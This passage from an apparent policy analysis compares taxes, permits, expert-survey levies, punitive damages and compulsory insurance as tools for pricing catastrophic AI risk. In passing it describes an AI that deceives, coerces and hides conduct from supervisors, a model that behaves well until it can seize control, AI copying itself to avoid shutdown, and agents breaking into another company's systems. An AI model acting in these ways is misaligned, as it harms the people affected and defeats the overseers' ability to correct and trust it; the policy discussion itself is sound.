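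The slope determines how strongly firms respond to a tax. With a slope of 2, a $2 million surprise changes the amount by one unit, but with a slope of 0.1 it changes the amount by 20 units. In the case behind Hill's proof, each further cut costs firms hardly more than the last, so they cut more than the damage justifies. For AI, a tax would then stop too many runs, so Hill's result doesn't support the worry that a tax would let dangerous runs through.

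Hill also covers situations in which the regulator knows some of the odds. With c at 2, d at 1 and m at zero, and with some simplifying assumptions, the advantage of permits is at least

(w² − s²) / 2

where s² is the variance of the amount under a tax when she uses the worst-case distribution, and w is how far the expected amount can shift from that distribution to another in her set. In Weitzman's example s² is 1 and w is zero, so the tax wins by 0.5. If w is 2, permits win by at least 1.5.

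To learn what climate scientists know about the slope, Hill contacted 14 lead authors from the relevant chapter of the UN climate panel's latest report. Five replied, and only one was willing to say much about it. When a compute tax starts, a regulator would know just as little about how AI developers respond to it, but she could learn from a few years of experience, and Hill's argument for permits would weaken as she did. If her set includes a distribution under which each run does $10 billion of expected harm, the argument gives no reason to prefer permits, because the best cap is zero runs and the best tax also stops every run.

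In *Maximin* (2020), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that worst-case rules are a bad basis for most regulation. They usually make people worse off because they ignore both the odds of the worst case and the cost of preventing it. When it does make sense to prevent a very unlikely disaster, ordinary expected value often supports doing so too. Sunstein accepts that maximin can be reasonable when nobody can assign odds, but finds it harder to defend when the precaution is very expensive or gives up very large gains. New technologies may also bring "miracles", the extremely good counterparts of worst cases. If a training run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 trillion public benefit, the two cancel out in expected value, but maximin counts only the loss.

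Sunstein has also long argued that precautions create their own dangers. If an American cap allowed a less careful country to build the most powerful AI first, that would be another worst case, and a regulator who refuses to consider odds can't say which of the two to avoid. Hill's rule is less open to this objection because it uses probabilities where they exist. But someone still has to decide which distributions belong in the set, and a single extreme one can determine the policy. In the bird flu dispute, a regulator following the rule would adopt the estimate of the most worried credible scientist. Hill finds that permits usually keep their advantage under the more flexible α-maxmin rule, provided the regulator puts enough weight on the worst case. If the regulator is neutral about uncertainty, neither instrument is consistently better.

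### Combining a cap with a tax

Marc Roberts and Michael Spence showed in 1976 that a regulator can combine a cap with a tax. She issues a fixed number of permits, sells extra ones at a high price to anyone who asks, and buys back unused ones at a low price. The high price is a ceiling on the market price of a permit, and the low price is a floor. In the table, she issues 50 permits with a floor of $40 million and a ceiling of $160 million, and each further unit is again worth $2 million less than the one before.

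| Value of the first unit | Units under a cap of 50 | Units under a $100 million tax | Units under permits with floor and ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 million | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| $200 million | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| $280 million | 50 | 90 | 60 |

With well-chosen prices, a cap with a price floor and ceiling does at least as well as a cap or a tax alone, because it can reproduce either one. It becomes a pure cap if the floor is zero and the ceiling is too high to be reached, and a tax if both are set at the same price. However, a ceiling is dangerous near a threshold because developers can cross the threshold by paying the ceiling price.

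Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell (2002) objected that Weitzman had compared the cap with a cruder tax than necessary. If the tax on each unit of compute equals that unit's expected harm, the rate rises as developers use more, and they stop at the best amount whatever compute turns out to be worth. In the example with d at 6, the rate would rise by $6 million with each unit, and the average loss would fall to zero, from $2.25 million under the flat tax or $0.25 million under the cap. This removes the loss from not knowing what compute is worth, but it doesn't correct errors in the estimate of harm. If the harm depends on the industry's total compute, the rate must too. A rate that rose with each company's own use would encourage companies to split up, much as a steep fee per run encourages them to split runs.

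Felipecalerof combines the two instruments differently, with a cap on all the compute a company uses for AI research and a tax below the cap that rises with use. The cap is for dangers that might appear suddenly, and the tax is for gradual harms to society. A separate cap on single training runs is a backstop. It would not be enough alone, because the final training run accounts for only about 10% of the compute used for AI research.

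### Trading permits among a few developers

Permit trading saves money because permits go to whoever values them most. If one developer's next unit of compute is worth $150 million and another's is worth $50 million, moving a permit from the second to the first gains $100 million. Trading carbon permits doesn't affect the harm, but trading compute permits can, which is why felipecalerof thinks cap-and-trade is a poor fit for AI. Suppose each unit used by a careful developer adds a 1 in 10 million chance of a $10 trillion loss, and each unit used by a reckless one adds a 1 in 100,000 chance. If the careful developer sells ten permits to the reckless one, the expected harm from those units rises from $10 million to $1 billion, although total compute is unchanged. The reckless developer may even outbid the careful one, because it spends less on precautions.

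Carbon markets include thousands of plants, so no single company can change the price much. If five developers shared 50 permits, the leader could buy 20 and leave them unused to hold back its rivals. Companies can also mislead the regulator. D'Amato and Dijkstra, in *Adoption incentives and environmental policy timing under asymmetric information*, describe earlier research on two firms and a regulator who doesn't expect them to manipulate her. Under a tax, the firms cut less pollution than they otherwise would so that she lowers the rate. With permits, both firms gain from a high price because it persuades her to issue more. A scheme that adjusts the number of permits to their price would encourage companies to manipulate the price in this way.

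In D'Amato and Dijkstra's model, a single large polluter knows its costs better than the regulator does. A quota usually works better than a tax if the regulator sets the rule before the firm invests in cleaner technology. If the regulator waits until after the firm has decided whether to invest, the firm has a reason not to, because a cleaner firm gets a stricter quota. An AI developer that found a safer method needing less compute would face the same problem if the regulator responded by lowering its cap. The regulator could avoid this by announcing how the cap will change over the next few years, but would then be slower to react to unexpected progress.

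Competition law is another difficulty. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that American courts could treat a slowdown agreed among rival developers as an illegal agreement to restrict output. A congressional cap would not need such an agreement, but if developers sold permits to each other, the same few rivals would still be negotiating over how much each may train. To avoid this, the government could auction the permits itself, or give each developer a limit that it can't sell, as the AI Futures Project's percentage rules do.

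Because there are so few developers, the regulator could also allow trades but approve each one separately. In the example where a trade gains $100 million, she should refuse if the buyer would raise the chance of a $10 trillion loss by at least 1 in 100,000 more than the seller would have. Comparing two companies may be easier than estimating the danger from either, but she still has to put a number on the difference.

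## A fee set by surveying experts

A regulator who needs to know the probability that a training run will cause a catastrophe could survey the people best placed to judge it, including the developer's own employees. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes a levy based on such a survey, as part of an AI Disaster Insurance Program. Developers would pay a fee, and in return the government would promise to cover losses too large for private insurers. Trout acknowledges that a government could not pay anyone after an extinction, so for that risk the fee is only a Pigouvian levy.

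### How the program would work

Every developer that trains a model above a threshold of effective compute would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. The fee would rise with the run's effective compute. A government agency, such as the Department of Homeland Security, would estimate the loss from various disasters. Experts would estimate the probabilities in answer to questions such as how likely an AI trained with a given amount of compute is to cause a given disaster within a given period. If they think a run adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $20 billion one, the fee would be $100 million plus $20 million, or $120 million.

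The government would repeat the survey regularly, perhaps every year, and keep the fee scale fixed between surveys. A developer that skipped the latest survey could not train a new model above the threshold, and one that answered several in a row might get a small discount.

Trout expects a survey to cost less than inspecting developers and to draw on more of what they know. A developer that discovers a serious flaw in its methods can raise its estimate of the danger without revealing the flaw. He also wants to avoid the weakness of the old nuclear fees, which rewarded operators only for building a smaller reactor. Survey questions that mention only compute would have the same weakness. To reward care, the survey would have to ask about particular safeguards or companies, and outside experts may know too little about a company's internal controls to answer.

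Trout would spend part of the revenue on safety research that helps developers lower their fees. Suppose a $30 million project would save each of five developers $10 million. Together they would gain $50 million, but none of them would pay $30 million alone, and each would rather let the others pay. Trout's solution is quadratic financing, a matching rule that Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl published in 2019. A project with contributions c₁ to cₙ receives

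funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

If each of the five developers gives $1.2 million, the project receives the full $30 million, including $24 million from the program. If one developer gives $6 million and the others give nothing, the project receives only that $6 million. The rule directs public money to research that many developers want, but it also rewards a developer that splits its $6 million among five fake contributors. Trout would guard against this and against developers agreeing to back each other's projects, which would be easy to arrange in an industry with so few large companies.

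### Paying for honest answers

Nobody can check an estimate of 1 in 100,000 against events in time to reward the expert who gave it. In 2004 Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed a way to reward honest answers when the truth is unavailable, which he called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each respondent chooses an answer from a list and predicts what share of the other respondents will choose each one. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

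score = ln(actual share ÷ geometric mean of the predicted shares)

The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. Suppose the survey asks whether a run adds at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe. Forty percent of respondents answer yes, and each of them predicts that 40% will answer yes. The other 60% answer no, and each of them predicts that 20% will answer yes.

| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share (geometric mean) | Score |
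|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 26% | +0.42 |
| No | 60% | 71% | −0.17 |

Those who answered yes earn more, although they are in the minority. In a full version of the method, respondents also earn points for accurate predictions.

The method encourages honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. A worried expert expects 40% of the panel to answer yes. She knows that calmer colleagues expect fewer, so she thinks the average prediction will be too low and "yes" will be surprisingly common. A calm expert expects 80% to answer no, knows that worried colleagues expect fewer, and reaches the same conclusion about "no". Only one of them will be right, but each expects to do best by telling the truth if the others do too.

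Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested the method on people with a reason to lie. They asked 133 participants which of 72 names and terms they recognised, without telling them that 24 were invented. Some participants earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to know, and they claimed to recognise more of both the real and the invented items. Others earned the same 10 cents per item but could also win $25 if their truth-serum score was in the top third. They claimed to know fewer of the invented items than people with neither incentive, and about as many of the real ones.

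### Developers who want a low fee

A participant in that experiment could earn at most $2.40 by claiming to know all 24 invented items, about a tenth of the $25 prize. If a developer could reduce its fee from $100 million to $1 million by lying, the reward would have to be about $1 billion to keep the same proportion. Trout suggests increasing the rewards dramatically or, more cheaply, ignoring a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. Developers could still agree to reduce one another's fees by giving low estimates, but each would gain by breaking the agreement and raising its rivals' fees. Ignoring a developer's own answers could also encourage it to overstate the danger, since this would burden its competitors and lose it only some of its survey reward.

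Trout would also have independent experts far outnumber developers, impose heavy fines for collusion and pay whistleblowers modest rewards. Participants could not poll experts shortly before the survey, because the truth serum works only if people base their predictions on their own opinions. If everyone already knows that 40% will answer yes, everyone predicts 40%, and both answers score zero whether or not they are honest. A ban on private polls may not prevent this, because AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute publish surveys of experts, and each year's fee would roughly reveal the panel's answers.

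Even an honest panel can be wrong. The participants in the experiment knew whether they had seen a word before, whereas no expert knows the chance that a training run ends in catastrophe. If everyone on the panel holds the same mistaken view, nobody loses anything by reporting it. Trout hopes larger rewards will encourage respondents to gather more information. They may, but a respondent can also raise her score by studying what her colleagues are likely to say, which gives the regulator no information about AI.

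Trout considers the theory sound but wants more tests. Lehmann (2024) reviewed methods for eliciting beliefs that nobody can verify and suggests that simpler, more intuitive methods may be easier to test and apply.

### Eight weeks of debate

The truth serum assumes that respondents start with the same beliefs and disagree only because they have different information. If that were true of AI experts, sharing their information should bring their estimates together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports on the Forecasting Research Institute's attempt to do this in April and May 2023.

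The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Participants read background material, argued on an online forum and held video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The table shows their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

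| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger more seriously, not because the sceptics had persuaded them.

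Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Different expectations for the next few years do not explain it either. Participants and organisers proposed about 250 questions that might settle the dispute by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

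The groups disagreed more about the longer term. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

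The two groups' answers reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group had in mind the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The concerned group also placed more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* thought this might simply follow from their position, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen.

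The groups' estimates were closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, including a large fall in population or well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. This agreement is of little use for setting a levy, because at a discount rate of 2%, $100 of damage five centuries from now counts as half a cent today.

The economist Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start with the same beliefs and all know one another's current estimates cannot disagree. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* mentions doubts that this result applies to real disputes, especially because it assumes identical starting beliefs. After eight weeks, the two medians in the institute's study still differed by a factor of more than 160. The participants either did not reason as the theorem requires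 or did not start with the same beliefs, and the truth serum depends on people doing both.

Experts whose starting beliefs differ can sometimes earn more by lying. Suppose a sceptic thinks the field is alarmist and expects 70% of the panel to answer "yes", while a worried expert thinks it is complacent and expects only 50%. If the sceptic knows this, he expects the average prediction to fall below 70%. He therefore expects "yes" to be more common than the panel predicted, and expects to earn more by answering "yes" even though he doesn't believe it. Weaver and Prelec doubted that any real survey meets all the assumptions, but the method still worked in their experiments, which did not involve two groups with opposed views of the world.

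### From many answers to one fee

Trout doesn't say how the government should combine the experts' answers into one probability. Suppose three experts give the three estimates in the running example.

| Rule | Combined probability | Fee for a $10 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | About 1 in 3,000 | $3.4 billion |
| Geometric mean | 1 in 100,000 | $100 million |
| Median | 1 in 100,000 | $100 million |

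In the carbon section's example, a levy of $100 million allows 50 runs, half of the total, and a levy of $3.4 billion allows none. The same honest survey answers can therefore lead to either outcome.

The arithmetic mean gives the expected harm if each expert is equally likely to be right, and it suits a dispute between rival theories, one of which is correct. Its weakness is that the highest estimate accounts for 99% of the total. If the expert who said 1 in 10 million changed her answer to zero, the fee would fall by only about $300,000.

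The geometric mean suits a dispute in which experts all estimate the same quantity with random errors. Suppose the true probability is 1 in 100,000 and experts are as likely to overestimate it a hundredfold as to underestimate it a hundredfold. With enough experts, the geometric mean comes close to the truth, while the arithmetic mean remains far too high. But one answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero, so the regulator would have to set a minimum.

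The median is the hardest to manipulate. If one of 100 respondents raises his answer from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, a fee based on the arithmetic mean rises by about $50 billion and one based on the geometric mean rises by 6%. The median doesn't change if his answer was already above it. But the median can jump when a panel splits into two camps. If 51 members say 1 in 10 million and 49 say 1 in 1,000, the fee is $1 million. If two of the 51 change their answer to 1 in 1,000, the fee rises to $10 billion.

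The forecasters in the institute's study look more like two camps with rival theories than like people making random errors, which supports using the arithmetic mean. At the end of the study, the mean for all 22 participants was 12.1% and the median was 2.2%. The sceptics' median rose during the study while their mean fell, so whether they appear to have become more worried depends on which measure is used. But the arithmetic mean depends heavily on who is on the panel. It would be about 21% with nine concerned members for every sceptic, and about 3% with the ratio reversed. An official who chooses the experts would therefore have great influence over the fee without changing anyone's forecast.

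### Asking underwriters about detailed scenarios

Someone has to think of a disaster before anyone can estimate its probability. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) consider this the central difficulty with AI and propose a procedure to address it. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. Insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risks, estimate how likely the events are over a given period and how much damage they would do. The agency combines these estimates with evidence from real incidents, publishes the result and writes another story.

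The American programme that supports terrorism insurance already does part of this. In one exercise, it asked insurers to imagine a car bomb containing radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning. They had to estimate the property damage, business interruption and claims from injured workers, but not the odds of such an attack. Carpenter and colleagues sketch a similar scenario in which a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and exposes 5,000 subway passengers to it.

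The agency calculates the expected yearly loss by multiplying each scenario's frequency by its damage and adding up the results. A disaster that happens once in 10,000 years and costs $500 billion contributes $50 million a year. An analyst who works from past events leaves this disaster out unless she happens to think of it. If there is a 20% chance that she does, her estimate is on average $40 million too low.

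Separating the writers from the underwriters is meant to keep a vivid story from seeming more likely than it is. A writer can invent a frightening plot, and a sceptical underwriter can give it odds close to zero. The separation helps only if the underwriters are calmer than the writers. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that if the underwriters are also too anxious, a single story could raise the estimated risk enough for a regulator to ban the technology.

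A story also shows where someone could intervene. In the subway example, a developer might detect the terrorist's questions, or the police might check laboratories for the ingredients. Underwriters could then estimate the risk again with that precaution in place, and the developer could see from the difference how much its fee should fall. Developers can learn this from Trout's survey only if officials think to ask about the right precautions.

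The method leaves out disasters that nobody has imagined, so the fee would be too low even if the set of estimates were complete and correct. The estimates also aren't based on past losses. The mathematical model in *Dark Speculation* assumes that underwriters' errors in estimating losses average out to zero, but underwriters with similar training might all make the same mistake.

Detail creates a further problem because a more precise story is less likely to come true exactly as written. Suppose an underwriter puts the odds of one exact story at 1 in a billion, and the loss would be $10 trillion. If there are 100 equally likely variations, with different places, dates or weapons, the total probability is 1 in 10 million and the fee is $1 million. With 10,000 variations the fee is $100 million, and with a million it is $10 billion. Someone has to judge how many variations there are, and experts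 could disagree about that as widely as they now disagree about the total probability.

Scenarios could still improve Trout's survey by replacing a question about catastrophe in general with questions about each step in a scenario. The sceptics in the institute's study were usually unmoved by theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. A laboratory can measure whether a model gives a would-be terrorist useful help. Experts would then have to estimate only the steps nobody can test, such as how many people would attempt an attack.

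## Liability, punitive damages and compulsory insurance

A court can set a charge after the damage is known, whereas a survey can only estimate it beforehand, but a developer is judgment-proof if the damage exceeds what it can pay. Suppose a developer with $500 billion of assets trains a model that adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer can pay at most $500 billion, so its expected payment is only $5 million.

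This gap gives the developer too little reason to buy precautions. A safeguard that costs $3 million and halves the probability of catastrophe would reduce the expected harm to other people by $50 million but save the developer only $2.5 million. A safeguard that halves the damage, from $10 trillion to $5 trillion, would save the developer nothing, because either amount would bankrupt it. Better forecasts would not close the gap, because the developer bears 5% of the expected harm whichever expert is right about the odds.

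### Proving fault

American victims usually have to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks this will rarely work against AI developers. When a driver hits a pedestrian, Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?*, the court asks whether he was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk. A court would likewise ask whether a developer skipped a standard precaution, not whether it should have trained the model. Weil wants courts to apply strict liability instead, as they already do to people who blast with dynamite.

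The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a law along these lines, summarised in its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). Strict liability would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP if they kill at least 100 people, seriously injure 500, do $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupt critical infrastructure. Contracts that shift this liability to smaller companies would be void. But the summary includes neither compulsory insurance nor punitive damages, so the developer in the example would still expect to pay $5 million.

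*Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld, 2026) warns that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect, if it raises their cost of insuring against injury by more than the added safety is worth to them. Someone who gains safety worth $50 a year but pays $80 more for insurance is $30 worse off. The objection seems weaker for a catastrophe, because few people could insure themselves against one.

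### Damages for a near miss

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes to address the judgment-proof problem by making developers pay for catastrophe risk when a smaller, related accident happens. He imagines an AI system that recruits patients for a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people and conceals this from its supervisors. A hundred patients suffer $100,000 of harm each and sue, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. But the developer could not have been confident that a deceptive system would fail in such a limited way. Weil would therefore add punitive damages, an award on top of the plaintiffs' actual losses, for the risk of catastrophe that the developer took.

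For the developer's expected payment to equal the expected harm, the award has to take account of how likely the smaller accident was:

added damages = expected catastrophic loss ÷ chance of the accident

If the expected catastrophic loss is $100 million and the accident has a 1% chance of happening, the added damages are $10 billion. Before training, the developer's expected cost from these damages is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million, which equals the Pigouvian levy.

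Weil's example does not divide by the probability of the smaller accident. He supposes that the drug-trial system had a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss and sets punitive damages at the expected loss of $2 billion, or $20 million per patient. That amount is correct only if the smaller accident was certain to happen. If it had a 1% chance, the developer would have expected to pay $20 million in punitive damages for $2 billion of expected harm.

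The full formula, in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, does include the division:

a plaintiff's punitive damages = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm that nobody could pay for. CP is the plaintiff's own loss, and CT is the total payable harm the developer's conduct could be expected to cause. But Weil then suggests estimating CT from the harm the system has actually done, which would remove the division again.

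The last term measures how closely the accident is related to the catastrophe. If precautions that halve the expected harm from an accident also halve the risk of catastrophe, its E is 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10%, its E is 0.2. EP is the value for the plaintiff's accident and EA is the average. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of deceiving patients and a 1% chance of miscalculating a dose, and either accident would do $20 million of harm. With E at 1 for deception and 0.2 for miscalculation, victims of deception would receive $8.3 billion in punitive damages and victims of miscalculation $1.7 billion. The developer's expected payment is still $100 million, but it now has more reason to prevent deception.

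### The ratio of two probabilities

A court could award these damages without knowing the absolute chance of catastrophe. Another way to write the rule is

added damages = loss × (chance of catastrophe ÷ chance of accident)

Suppose two experts agree that there would be one $10 trillion catastrophe for every 1,000 accidents of a certain kind, but one thinks both events are a hundred times rarer than the other does. Both would support an award of $10 billion per accident. If the more optimistic expert is right, developers will pay it a hundred times less often, and no official has to revise a rate.

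But experts may disagree just as widely about the ratio. In the bird flu dispute, the two sides differed far more about what would follow an infection than about how often infections occur. The table keeps the chance of the smaller accident at 1% and uses the three probabilities from the running example.

| Added probability of catastrophe | Accidents per catastrophe | Added damages | Expected payment by a developer with $500 billion |
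|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 100,000 | $100 million | $1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | $10 billion | $100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | $1 trillion | About $5 billion |

At the highest probability, the damages are twice what the developer owns, so it expects to pay about half of the $10 billion of expected harm, which is still ten times what it would expect to pay under ordinary liability. Weil writes that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover losses up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum, but acknowledges that 10 near misses would be too few to deter the most extreme risks.

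### Objections and Weil's replies

American law limits punitive damages in several ways. Courts award them only for malice or recklessness, which victims could rarely prove against an AI developer. Courts have also never based an award on a disaster that did not happen, according to Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. The constitutional right to due process limits how far punitive damages may exceed the plaintiffs' losses. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards far above nine times those losses would be acceptable. A $10 billion award for a $20 million accident would be 500 times the losses.

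Weil replies that punitive damages exist partly because ordinary damages can deter too little, which can be true with or without malice. But in the 2024 AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he said he did not expect courts to agree. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued decades ago that damages should rise when wrongdoers often escape liability, and courts didn't adopt their argument. Weil is more hopeful about legislation, which could drop the malice requirement and give developers the advance notice that due process requires.

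A legislature could also give juries a fixed formula. The economist Robin Hanson earlier suggested multiplying damages for each item an accident matches on a list of danger signs. Weil considers this formula arbitrary because it gives every sign the same weight and many signs are matters of degree. The multiplier would also replace the disputed ratio without anyone having estimated that ratio.

Juries would make mistakes, but Weil argues that this matters little if the mistakes average out, because developers respond to the damages they expect. If the correct award is $10 billion, and half of all juries award $2 billion and the other half $18 billion, the average is still correct. But people who estimate small probabilities tend to be wrong by a multiple. If half the juries award ten times too little and half ten times too much, the awards are $1 billion and $100 billion, and the average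 is about five times the correct amount.

The risk is difficult to estimate, but Weil points out that a regulator who writes safety rules must estimate it too, and earlier than a jury, which has seen how a particular system failed. His own rule limits the jury's advantage, however, because it bases damages on what a reasonable developer would have estimated when it trained or released the model. Jurors can use the accident as evidence of what the developer should have known, but they must not treat the risk as higher merely because something went wrong.

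The proposal works worst if catastrophe would come without a smaller accident first. Suppose a dangerous model would behave well until it could take control, so that the chance of a revealing accident is 1 in a million instead of 1 in 100. With an expected catastrophic loss of $100 million, the damages would have to be $100 trillion, and a developer with $500 billion would expect to pay only $500,000. Developers might also train away the small, embarrassing failures without making the model any safer. Weil concedes both points, but he expects that some systems will try to take control and fail, and that others will pursue a narrow goal without trying to avoid detection. If near misses turn out to be unlikely, he would consider requiring approval before release.

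Chen reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model of AI products. Making developers pay more than the harm they cause in ordinary accidents can improve welfare. But when developers can direct research specifically at extreme risks, no liability rule makes them do the right amount of that research, and regulation that limits those risks can work better.

### Making developers buy cover

Compulsory insurance would give an insurer a financial stake in the risk before any accident. Under Weil's version, a regulator estimates the worst harm a model could do and bases the required cover on that estimate. The developer may release the model if an insurer will sell it that cover at a price it can afford. This is meant to restrain developers who underestimate the danger, since an insurer that accepted their estimate would lose money if it proved too low.

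Insurance of this kind depends on liability. The *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* suggested that insurance alone would make AI companies bear their costs. Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the draft, objected that it probably would not. If a developer owes victims nothing, its liability policy pays nothing, and the insurer has no reason to inspect its safeguards.

Insurance could also turn punitive damages into a charge that developers pay before training. If the developer in the example insured itself against the $10 billion award, the fair premium would be $100 million, the same as the levy. The insurer would have to estimate the 1% chance of the smaller accident and predict the ratio a jury would use. Lawmakers would first have to settle whether developers may insure punitive damages, which some states, including California and New York, do not allow.

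Without such damages, the premium would reflect very little of the expected loss from a catastrophe. Weil told AXRP that policies tend to cover at most about $10 billion. Under a policy with that limit, a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss adds only $100,000 to the fair premium. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, accepts that an insurer has no more at stake in an extreme catastrophe than a paid auditor does. He would require insurers to publish their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight of the risks that premiums don't cover.

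Weil still prefers insurers to the private verifiers that developers would have to hire under the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026. A verifier that depends on developers for repeat business has a reason to be lenient, while an insurer that is too lenient pays for the accidents. He also expects many precautions against ordinary losses to make catastrophes less likely. His example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in exposed weak safeguards and containment failures that could also lead to a far worse event. Nobody has measured how much the precautions against ordinary losses and catastrophes overlap, a question that the E terms in his damages formula also raise.

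### A narrow mandate

Trout, who works at an AI insurance company, would limit the mandate to catastrophic losses. Insurance always encourages some carelessness, which economists call moral hazard, because a company that no longer pays for its accidents has less reason to prevent them. Suppose a developer spends $5 million on precautions when $20 million would be best. Insurance might reduce that spending to $3 million, but the insurer's inspections and discounts might then add $10 million. The developer would then spend $13 million and be safer overall than it was without insurance.

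Trout expects the gain to be largest for catastrophes that injure outsiders. Customers stop buying products that hurt them, so a company has a reason to prevent such accidents even without an insurer. Competition doesn't protect outsiders in the same way, and executives racing for market share tend to neglect rare disasters. A broad mandate covering many small risks would therefore achieve less than a narrow one with high coverage limits.

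The mandate should lead developers to form the single specialised insurer that Trout favours, ideally a mutual owned by its customers. If five equal members shared a $10 billion loss, each would pay $2 billion, so each would want to know how the other four train their models. Trout would not let a developer satisfy the mandate with an insurer that it alone owns, because the developer would then be paying the premium to itself.

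Lawmakers could also make developers share losses without an insurer. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal for "shared residual liability", under which each developer would bear part of the cost of a rival's catastrophe. The developers would decide for themselves how to reduce their shared risk, for example by sharing their safety methods. Five developers with $500 billion each could pay a quarter of a $10 trillion loss. For a run with $100 million of expected harm, they would together expect to pay $25 million, compared with $5 million for one developer alone.

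### Cyber insurance as a warning

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose 2025 paper Trout cites, draw the opposite lesson from cyber insurance. They argue that liability and insurance have done little to secure companies' computer systems, and they see little reason to expect better results with AI. Critics of insurance as regulation have also found that some insurers underpriced policies to win customers, failed to coordinate with one another, or encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide information.

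Part of the evidence comes from more than 60 interviews that Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods conducted with people who handle cyberattacks, including lawyers, investigators and insurers. After a breach, the threat of liability often leads lawyers to take charge of the investigation to keep its findings confidential. Some tell investigators not to write a report, because plaintiffs might obtain it. The insurer then can't learn which safeguard failed, so it can't set accurate premiums or warn its other clients.

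Early cyber premiums were crude. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues at the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 American policies and found that many insurers charged a flat rate, some adjusted it for a company's revenue or industry, and only the more sophisticated considered its security practices. Insurers did learn from a large number of claims. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, they raised prices and began to insist on basic protections such as two-step logins.

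Trout's single insurer would avoid some of these failures because, like the American nuclear pool, it would have no competitors. But developers' lawyers would still try to keep accident reports secret unless the mandate required members to hand them over. The insurer would also have to price catastrophes without a stream of claims like the one cyber insurers used to learn which precautions matter.

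### Pandemics and terrorism

Pandemic insurance is an example of a private market that stayed small. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, many American insurers excluded viruses from their standard business policies, and few companies bought separate cover. In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of bonds on which investors would lose money in a pandemic, with that money going to poor countries. Investors in the riskier bonds received more than 11 percentage points above the market interest rate. The bonds paid out about $132.5 million in 2020, but only after Covid-19 had spread around the world. Weil cites an estimate that the pandemic cost the United States alone $16 trillion.

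Before the attacks of September 2001, insurers covered terrorism in ordinary business policies without charging separately for it. Afterwards they began to exclude it. Trout and colleagues recall that construction projects stalled and aircraft stayed on the ground because owners couldn't get cover. They fear insurers would react the same way after an AI disaster. In their worst case, an event that did $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew.

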